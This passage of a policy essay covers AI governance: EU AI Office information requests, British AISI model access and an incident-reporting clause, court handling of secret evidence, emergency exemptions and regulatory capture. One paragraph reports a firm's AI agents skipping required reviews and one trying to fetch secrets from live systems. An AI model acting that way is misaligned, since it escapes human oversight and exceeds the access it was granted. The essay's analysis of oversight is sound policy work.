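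Article 90 lets a panel of outside scientists prompt an inquiry by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel, which has 60 members according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. These powers make it harder for the Commission to protect a favoured company by not asking questions. But the Commission may decide not to act on an alert, and the Act does not require it to publish one.

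The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 gives the figure of 30 for the safety inquiry, but Mondaq's account is more specific.

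The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company familiar with EU competition law, under which companies need not answer a simple request. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for certain AI systems under the AI Act. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 requires providers to supply the information, and the Act allows fines for refusals as well as false answers.

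The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not identify them when she confirmed to Euractiv that the first requests had been sent, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. There is a fair reason to withhold the names, because a request is not a finding of wrongdoing and publicity could damage an innocent company. But without them, competitors and journalists cannot tell whether the Commission put the same questions to every company in a similar position. The Commission could fix much of this problem by publishing the questions immediately and the names after it closes the inquiry.

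These powers suit an inquiry lasting weeks or months better than an emergency. They may help in an emergency mainly if the AI Office has used them beforehand. If it already knows how a company tests its safeguards and has working access to the model, it can check a reported jailbreak much sooner than an agency that must first write to the company.

### Britain's AISI and the October clause

Britain built its technical expertise before giving it legal powers. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, before and after release, in what the minister Kanishka Narayan called voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because access was voluntary, AISI could start work without waiting for Parliament, and companies may tell a partner things they would hide from an inspector. But a company or its own government can end that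 cooperation.

In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

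AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had reversed its request. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Narayan later said the British government had worked with the White House to keep AISI's access. The interruption was short, but it showed that AISI's access depends on decisions in Washington. The US request had a plausible security purpose, but the same kind of request could also keep an allied agency from contradicting American officials during a dispute.

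The British government also chooses what to reveal. In January 2026 an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, when peers asked about the suspension of Anthropic's models, a minister volunteered that AISI had been among the few organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commercial confidentiality may explain the first answer, but the government disclosed the information when it made Britain look well prepared. Parliament has also had trouble questioning AISI directly. In a letter of 7 September, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone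 unconfirmed for almost two months.

On 19 October the government proposed a clause on AI incidents for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. The House of Lords added the clause, and MPs then debated it. Miller's opinion article *Cyber security*, written while the bill was still before Parliament, explains that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The government still has to consult the industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, so passing the bill would not settle how the power works.

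Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as much broader, giving wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refuse. She argues that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. She also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. This objection is serious because most of the power's limits will be set in later regulations, which Parliament usually cannot amend.

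Smith also warns that such rules could delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. These figures suggest that a small market cannot assume foreign developers will accept whatever conditions it sets, but they describe releases before the clause existed, so they are not evidence of its effects.

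Miller thinks the clause is too weak. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller's company, HelmGuard, found that its own agents had skipped required reviews and that one had tried to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped the attempt, so there was no incident to report. Miller has a commercial interest in closer monitoring of AI agents, but aviation regulators collect near-miss reports for the same reason he gives, that they reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

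Before the clause was published, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, complained that the government's plans placed no obligation on AI developers. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* also reports her concern that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, who are the victims of those incidents. The clause partly addresses her concerns if its regulations cover developers. It does not provide the statutory powers for AISI that Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, sought in three amendments. An official deciding whether to suspend a model usually needs evidence before something goes wrong, but an incident power obtains it afterwards.

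A government can abuse a power to demand information too, by burdening a critic with excessive questions or leaking the critic's secrets to a competitor. The British bill would allow information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That means fewer foreign agencies might receive a developer's secrets, but it does not stop British officials from asking for too much.

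### Auditors and employees

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires audits of AI developers. An auditor can read internal records and report on them without putting the company's secrets in a government file. But an audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework has the same weakness as California's law, since a developer that sets a low standard can easily meet it. The company being audited also usually pays the auditor.

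Where an auditor gets the evidence matters as much as who pays the auditor. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. For several years, its auditor had accepted documents about some of the money without confirming directly with the bank that supposedly held it. Someone auditing an AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on test results the developer chose. Running some of the tests independently and getting records of computing use from the cloud provider would be safer.

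An employee may be the only person who knows that a company ran a test and hid the result. California's SB 53 protects staff who tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Any other employee who finds a failed test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct, and hiding a bad result is not always illegal. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

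Officials who know that the intelligence behind an order is weak also need protection. US intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but a complaint about the president can be blocked. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence had seven days to send it to Congress, but on the Justice Department's advice he held it for about a month and released it only after the dispute became public. An official with doubts about an AI shutdown order could face the same obstacle, because the executive branch would control both the order and the complaint process.

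### How a court can test secret evidence

When a government relies on intelligence, a court can require it to give the affected company a summary, often called a gist. A summary might reveal that officials believe a foreign military unit used a particular jailbreak in May, without revealing how they know. If even this would expose a source, some courts hold a closed hearing, which the company and its lawyers cannot attend. In Britain, a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate represents the company's interests at that hearing. The advocate reads the secret material, argues that the government should disclose more of it, and challenges the rest.

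After the September 11 attacks, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, partly on secret evidence. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could help make hearings on their detention fair, but ruled that each detainee had to know enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. Detailed open allegations could be enough even if much of the supporting evidence stayed secret, but general assertions were not enough when the decision rested mainly on secret material.

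The court found that four detainees had not received a fair hearing. The government had disclosed that large sums passed through one detainee's bank account, but had kept secret the evidence connecting the money to terrorism. A government could similarly disclose a jailbreak to an AI developer but withhold the evidence that a hostile state had used it. The developer could dispute how serious the flaw was, but could not contest the most important claim, that a hostile state had used it.

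But a developer could not count on the same standard, because the 2009 case was about personal liberty. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the government did not always have to provide that much detail to an immigration officer who brought a discrimination claim after losing his security clearance. Courts would probably treat a company that has lost access to a market more like Tariq than like a detainee.

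The *Kadi* judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are closer to the position of a company facing an emergency order, because they concerned property. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001, after the United Nations listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. In 2008 the court accepted that officials did not have to warn him beforehand, since he could have moved his money. But it ruled that they should have told him the reasons when they froze his assets, or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could defend himself and a court could review the decision. It left the freeze in place for up to three months to give the EU time to correct the procedure.

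The EU then sent Kadi a summary of reasons and kept him on the list. In its second judgment, in 2013, the court held that judges must check whether at least one sufficient reason has a solid factual basis. If the authorities withhold evidence and the court rejects their grounds for secrecy, it decides the case on the disclosed material alone. If secrecy is justified, the court can look for a compromise, such as a summary, and must consider how far the secrecy weakens the evidence. None of the allegations against Kadi met this test. The rule gives officials a reason to disclose what they can, because needless secrecy may make them lose the case. The judgment came too late to help Kadi, whose assets had been frozen for more than a decade.

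The main criticism of special advocates is that they cannot take full instructions. Once they have read the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court allows it. Suppose the government's secret evidence is that an account sent thousands of suspicious prompts to a model. The developer might know that the account belonged to a contractor it had hired to test the safeguards. The special advocate would see the account name but could not ask the developer about it, and the developer would not know to explain it. In 2011 most of Britain's special advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair.

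Closed hearings are still better than leaving the evidence unexamined. In 2004 special advocates helped a Libyan detainee known as M win his release, after a tribunal found that the secret and open evidence together did not justify the suspicion against him. They can also expose needless secrecy. When the UK Supreme Court heard a challenge by Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to restrictions on its business, the Treasury persuaded the judges to read a secret judgment from a lower court. The judges concluded in 2013 that nothing in it affected their reasoning.

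American courts have no general system of special advocates. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company had a constitutional right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it before losing its property, but not to see the classified evidence. President Obama had ordered the company to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. An AI developer could claim a similar right if an order made its product unsaleable. But if the decisive evidence is classified, the government can show it to the judge alone, with no one present who has a duty to argue against it.

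Unlike an informer's report, evidence about an AI model can often be checked by repeating the experiment, as anyone with Amazon's report could have done in June. Officials can keep the source of a tip secret while giving the prompts, the model version and the scoring method to an evaluator with security clearance. A special advocate would need such an evaluator's help anyway, since few barristers could tell whether attack code works. Repeating the experiment could settle within days whether the jailbreak worked and whether a repair had stopped it, but not whether a foreign intelligence service had used the jailbreak.

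## Who is exempted from the rules, and who decides?

Even when there is evidence that a model is dangerous, someone must still decide who has to stop using it. On 26 June 2026, with the order against Anthropic still in force, the US government let about 100 institutions use Mythos 5 again while other customers waited. An exemption like this can be the most sensible part of an emergency order, because the people who defend hospitals and power grids may need the model to do it. But it is also easy to abuse, because an official can excuse a friend from the order without distorting the definition of danger.

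Legislators can exempt a whole category, such as research. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold and its exemption for non-commercial systems work this way. Legislators can't easily use a category to single out one company, but companies can lobby for a category that fits them or rearrange their business to qualify. Officials can also exempt individual applicants, which helps in cases nobody foresaw but also lets those officials hand out favours. Finally, a state can exempt itself, usually to protect its military and intelligence secrets, which frees it from the rules in the areas where it can do the most harm.

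### Research and open-source models

The EU's AI Act has exemptions of all these kinds. Its research exclusions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act after its July revision. Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Without these exclusions, a university might need compliance staff before it could train a model to study how models fail.

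The exclusion for development is based on the assumption that a product does little harm until somebody sells or uses it. That is less true of a frontier model, because someone could steal its weights before release. A company could also keep its most capable model in-house and call the work development. The Act partly prevents this, since a company that uses its own AI system in the EU for its intended purpose has put it "into service" and loses the exclusion. But most frontier developers are American, and using a system in-house in California does not put it into service in the EU.

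Providers of open-source models have lighter duties. They do not have to write the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires or prepare information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and architecture. Nobody can tell from the weights how the provider trained and tested the model, which the missing documentation would cover. The usual argument for the exemption, that the public can already inspect the model and that many providers are volunteers or universities, is therefore incomplete.

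Open models lose this relief once they enter the systemic-risk category, so the Act does not knowingly exempt the most dangerous ones. But it relies on the compute threshold to identify them, and more capable models fall below that threshold as training methods improve. Missing an open model is also harder to correct than missing a closed one because, as Maldonado points out, nobody can recall open weights after release. She would therefore have any evaluation done before publication.

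Companies have a reason to call a restricted model open. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Such a clause probably disqualifies a model from the Act's open-source exemption, but someone at the Commission has to read the licence and decide.

### When the state exempts itself

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so a private contractor that builds targeting software for an army is also exempt.

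The exempted uses may be the most dangerous ones. Under the Act, a company that sells software for sorting job applications will face detailed rules on data and human oversight, but an intelligence agency that uses AI to choose people for surveillance, or to attack another country's computers, will face none. If the Commission restricted a commercial model because it could write cyberweapons, a member state could still use its own system to write them.

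Defenders of the exclusion reply that the EU has no authority here. The Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the Act could not have changed that. They add that registering a military system, or describing it to 26 other governments, could reveal what it can do. Humanitarian law and national law still apply to military systems.

The point about authority is legally strong, but it rules out only supervision by the EU. The exclusion does not require member states to provide their own. Secrecy is a weaker argument, since a supervisor can work in secret. In Britain, a minister who issues an interception warrant to an intelligence agency needs the approval of a senior judge or former judge. In urgent cases the minister can issue the warrant first, and the judge must decide within three working days. A country could apply the same arrangement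 to its most dangerous military AI systems without publishing anything about them.

The word "exclusively" means that a system loses the exclusion if police also use it against ordinary crime. The exclusion mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exclusions also mention models. So, on a natural reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model must still test it and report incidents even if a defence ministry is one of its customers.

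A government might still stretch the national security label to cover, for example, the surveillance of protesters. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about French and Belgian phone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties that governments had placed on telecoms companies, and the AI Act's exclusion expressly covers private companies, which would make the ruling harder to use against that exclusion.

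The rules cover police systems, but outsiders can see less information about them. According to Osborne Clarke's text, public authorities and companies must register high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control in a closed section of the EU's database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

### Permission to use an unassessed system

The Act normally requires a conformity assessment, a check against its requirements, before anyone puts a high-risk AI system into use. Article 46 allows exceptions. Suppose floods hit a region, and its emergency service wants a new system for ranking calls by urgency. The procedure would run as follows:

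1. The applicant sends a justified request to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products.
2. The authority decides whether there are exceptional reasons of public security, protection of life and health, environmental protection, or protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.
3. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems.
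4. If satisfied, it authorises that one system, in its own country, for a limited period while the assessment continues.
5. It informs the Commission and the other member states, leaving out sensitive police data. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified.
6. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation unlawful, the Commission consults the government and companies involved and then decides. The national authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified.

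In a justified emergency, police and civil protection authorities may use the system without prior authorisation and request it during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

Article 46 therefore allows the check to happen later but keeps the same standard. It may even add scrutiny, because providers ordinarily carry out the assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, whereas an applicant under Article 46 has to convince a public authority.

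Most of the weaknesses are in what happens afterwards. The Act sets no maximum for the "limited period" and no deadline for the Commission's decision. Other governments have little reason to object to a system used only in another country, particularly if they may want the same treatment later. The Commission must consult the companies but not the people the system affects. A police force that discards a mistaken face match cannot undo the arrest that followed. It is too early to know how much these weaknesses matter, because the high-risk requirements for these uses do not apply until 2 December 2027.

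### The Mythos 5 list

The American exemption of June 2026 had fewer formalities. An annex to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter named the "trusted partners", roughly 100 US infrastructure operators and other institutions, according to *Mythos 5 Is Back, But the Government's Approval Model Has Changed* (2026), a commentary that relays Axios's account of the letter. Lutnick kept the right to change the list. Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that a day later it was still unclear which companies would get access.

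The Commerce Department approved the names, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic proposed them. Anthropic described the recipients by type, as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but this description does not include a test that an applicant could try to meet.

It is also unclear who could have appealed. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic, so a hospital missing from the list would probably have had to persuade Anthropic to apply on its behalf. US export rules let people "directly and adversely affected" by some decisions appeal to a senior Commerce official, but an omitted customer might not qualify. The list had legal force for only four days, until Lutnick lifted the licence requirement.

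A place on the list was still useful, because a bank or cloud provider with access to Mythos could find flaws in its own software while its competitors waited. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through Project Glasswing earlier in June. Even if every company on the list came from that group, about half the group was left out.

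Officials had defensible reasons for this secrecy. A public application process would have kept the model from defenders for weeks, and attackers would have learned from a published list whose employees to target. No published evidence suggests that officials chose favourites. But without the names or the criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the list was fair.

OpenAI's case was even less formal. Commerce had issued no order over GPT-5.6, so a company that officials left out of the preview may have had no legal decision to challenge.

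### What donations did to tariff exemptions

The best evidence of favouritism in exemptions comes from trade. In July 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, eventually covering imports worth about $550 billion a year. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a product for one year. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which USTR approved 1,022, or 14.6 per cent.

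They matched each application with the company's lobbying and with donations by its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and other affiliates for candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, so companies are unlikely to have donated in the hope of an exemption. Their statistical model has this form:

P(approval) = Φ(a + b₁R + b₂D + b₃L + controls)

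R and D are donations to Republicans and Democrats, and L is lobbying spending, each per million dollars of the company's assets. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. The controls include the company's size, profitability and industry, and the type of product. Some versions add measures of USTR's official criteria, such as whether the importer could buy a substitute outside China.

After controlling for those criteria, a one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, who held the White House, was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point higher chance of approval, while the same increase for Democrats was associated with a 3.40-point lower chance. For a fairly typical company in the sample, with $7.3 billion in assets, a one-standard-deviation increase is about $44,000 more to Republicans or $13,000 more to Democrats. Fotak and colleagues estimate that an approval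 added about $51 million to the market value of the median company.

The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most telling result. Companies that lobby may do better for a legitimate reason, because they give officials useful information. But a donation to Democrats doesn't help officials judge whether a product deserves an exemption, so retaliation is a more likely explanation for the penalty. The donation results held up when the researchers excluded Republican states and the industries that give most to Republicans. The lobbying result was weaker and lost statistical significance in several tests that allowed for differences between states.

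Political spending did not decide most cases. Under the model, USTR would have approved 928 applications without such spending, compared with the 1,022 it actually approved, though this net figure hides companies that lost exemptions because of their donations. The study calls a product's strategic importance to China, one of USTR's official criteria, the most important factor. This is doubtful, because the study's explanation is that USTR virtually never approved products on a list of Chinese strategic industries, yet its own summary figures show that 62 per cent of approved applications were for such products. The donation results do not depend on this claim, since they also appear in the version of the model without the official criteria.

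The study has other limits. Companies chose their own donations, so an unmeasured difference between Republican and Democratic donors could explain part of the gap. The sample covers about 13 per cent of the 52,747 applications and excludes private companies. The study also covers only one administration, although the researchers wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that they were then obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions under President Biden.

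They also looked at 14,671 requests for exemption from the steel and aluminium tariffs that the same administration had imposed in 2018. The Commerce Department ran that programme with oversight from an inspector general, an internal watchdog, and invited public comments. Donations and lobbying made no measurable difference to the outcomes. This is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two programmes, not from an experiment. Commerce also approved nearly 89 per cent of the steel and aluminium requests, so companies had less to gain from seeking favours. The inspector general warned in 2019 that unrecorded contacts between officials and interested companies gave an appearance of improper influence.

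### Rules for granting exemptions

The China programme already had several safeguards that reformers usually ask for. USTR published its criteria, applications and decision letters were available online, and exemptions expired after a year. Donations still seem to have influenced decisions. The steel programme's main addition was oversight by the department's own inspector general, so the comparison best supports that safeguard.

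Having a separate body decide exemptions, rather than the enforcer, would go further than the steel programme, in which Commerce decided the requests itself. The argument for this is that an official who controls both the restriction and the exemptions can restrict everyone and then exempt his supporters. A second body would slow decisions, and in AI it would need technical staff with security clearance. To limit the delay, the enforcer could grant exemptions for the first two weeks, and the second body could then confirm or cancel them.

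Published criteria work best when somebody other than the applicant can check them. When USTR asked importers whether their product belonged to China's strategic industries, almost none said yes, and many left the question blank. For a model like Mythos 5, "operates an electricity network" is a better criterion than "trusted partner". But such criteria are rigid. A volunteer who maintains software that thousands of companies use might deserve access more than most of those companies, yet fit no category. Maldonado proposes exemptions for academic researchers, developers of small models and small businesses, which would help some people in this position. But small users are not necessarily safe, since a criminal group can register a small business.

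Writing reasons takes staff time. If each explanation took an hour, one official would have needed nearly 30 years to explain all 52,747 decisions on Chinese goods, but would need less than three weeks to explain 100 places on an access list. The reasons must also be specific enough for a rejected applicant to compare its case with a successful one.

Researchers could detect favouritism in tariff exemptions because the applications and decisions were public, but their study appeared years after the decisions. A public register is therefore better at exposing favouritism than at stopping it in time. For AI, it would also show attackers who has a powerful model. To avoid this, the government could immediately publish the number of exemptions, the type of institution and the reasons, let a watchdog see the names, and publish the names once the danger has passed. The EU's database is closed,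 so regulators can see the details but journalists and rejected applicants cannot.

Expiry dates stop a temporary exemption from becoming permanent, but they also give officials leverage at each renewal. A company that needs a renewal every year has a reason not to criticise the people who grant it. If the law requires renewals, a body other than the enforcer should decide them, and the existing exemption should continue until that body decides, unless there is new evidence of danger.

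## Can the companies capture their regulator?

A company that captures its regulator can have a rule written or enforced to suit it, whereas an exemption only frees a company from a rule that still binds its competitors. Both sides of the AI debate accuse developers of attempting capture. Opponents of safety laws suspect that the largest developers want the laws in order to keep out start-ups, while supporters suspect that the same developers are keeping the laws weak.

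### Theories of capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

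US limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the oil industry. Stigler reasoned that refiners preferred the limits because cash would have attracted new refiners to share it. An industry with enough political power will therefore ask the state to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. Each company has a great deal to gain from such rules, and voters put up with them because each voter loses too little to make a fight worthwhile.

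He tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where rail journeys were short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks. The data fitted both predictions. But states with better roads also allowed heavier four-wheel trucks, which is what honest officials protecting the roads would have done. The railways' interests probably mattered, but the test doesn't show that the railways controlled the outcome.

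In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman amended the theory by giving the regulator several groups to please. Let p be the price the regulator allows, π(p) the industry's profit at that price, and M the regulator's political support, which falls as p rises and grows with profit. The regulator does best where

M_p + M_π × π′(p) = 0

Here M_p is the support lost through a slightly higher price, M_π the support gained from a little more profit, and π′(p) the extra profit the higher price brings. At the price a monopolist would choose, π′(p) is zero, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases its customers. The regulator will therefore not give the industry everything it wants. The same reasoning applies to AI if p is the amount of risk a safety rule allows. When an incident frightens the public, the regulator loses more support by allowing risk, so it tightens the rule. It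 may loosen the rule again once people lose interest.

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how regulators can be captured without any exchange of favours. Officials tend to trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to those of high status, and listen to those they know socially. Kwak cites an experiment in which players who had been labelled "stars", effectively at random, got better offers of money from other players. US bank regulators had plenty of chances to identify with banks. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. When officials from a new consumer agency visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive mistook a bank examiner for a member of their team, and the examiner replied, "No, I'm one of you."

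Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because an official who agrees with an industry may simply find its arguments convincing. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*.

### What would count as proof?

Stigler thought that one could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. That makes capture too easy to find, since almost any regulation benefits somebody. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more evidence:

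- an account of the public interest that somebody could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose an AI regulator drops a jailbreak test that developers disliked. If the test caught dangerous models at a reasonable cost, dropping it harmed the public. If the regulator's emails also show that it dropped the test because developers threatened to leave the country, there is good evidence of capture. But if it dropped the test because the test kept flagging safe models, the developers benefited without having captured the regulator.

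Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest American example, but they think even that case doesn't prove the airlines caused the policy. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, because companies rarely document improper influence. The test is right for accusing a particular agency of capture, but a legislature designing a new agency can guard against capture before anyone has proved it.

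They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or entirely replaced the regulation. People who call for abolishing an AI safety law because companies influenced it need to show strong capture, but they usually offer evidence only of influence.

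### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of regulatory capture in AI. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, 13 in the United States and four in Europe. The experts most often worried that companies would get weak rules or none. The use of regulation to hurt competitors came up in only three interviews.

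| Channel of influence | Example | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research centres or supplying their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about training data | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to famous executives | 7 |
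| Media capture | Shaping the coverage that officials and voters see | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Funding sympathetic candidates | 4 |

These counts measure which channels the experts thought important, not whether any channel changed a policy. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. None of the experts worked at a company developing general-purpose models, so the sample lacks the people who do the influencing. Most experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

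Wei and colleagues also cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported about $3 million for 2025. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

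AI companies and their backers are funding candidates who favor opposing policies, which makes it harder for any one of them to capture Congress. This competition does less to protect people whose interests no AI company shares. If every developer wants to keep its safety tests confidential, for example, neither side's political fund has a reason to support candidates who would require their publication.

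People move in both directions between companies and government. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. These moves are compatible with Kwak's theory, but an institute that tests frontier models also has few other places to recruit people who understand them.

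*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about AI turn for expertise to dominant companies, which have their own interests. Emergency powers make this dependence worse, because a regulator with a year to write a rule can also consult the companies' critics, while an official with six hours may hear only from the company that raised the alarm. This gives a company a quick way to hurt a competitor. In June, the warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which sells its own AI models, though its large investment in Anthropic gave it a reason to want Fable to succeed.

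### Do safety rules entrench the largest firms?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging start-ups. The R Street Institute explains how such a strategy could work. A costly rule lets established companies gain market share by "raising their rivals' costs". Sincere campaigners, whom economists call "Baptists" after the churches that backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales, first persuade lawmakers that a danger needs controlling. Industry lobbyists, the "bootleggers", then shape the law to suit their own interests.

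Rules that were otherwise useful have favoured large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far better than small ones, and that the bank reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. A regulator can also favour small companies. Under the oil import limits that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. A 1983 article on the Cato Institute's website says that small factories may gain from pollution rules if inspectors visit them less often.

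The frontier AI laws explicitly exempt small firms. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million, for example, falls below California's $500 million threshold and is not subject to the heavier duties. One expert told Wei and colleagues that worries about barriers to entry do not apply to "billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps small firms out.

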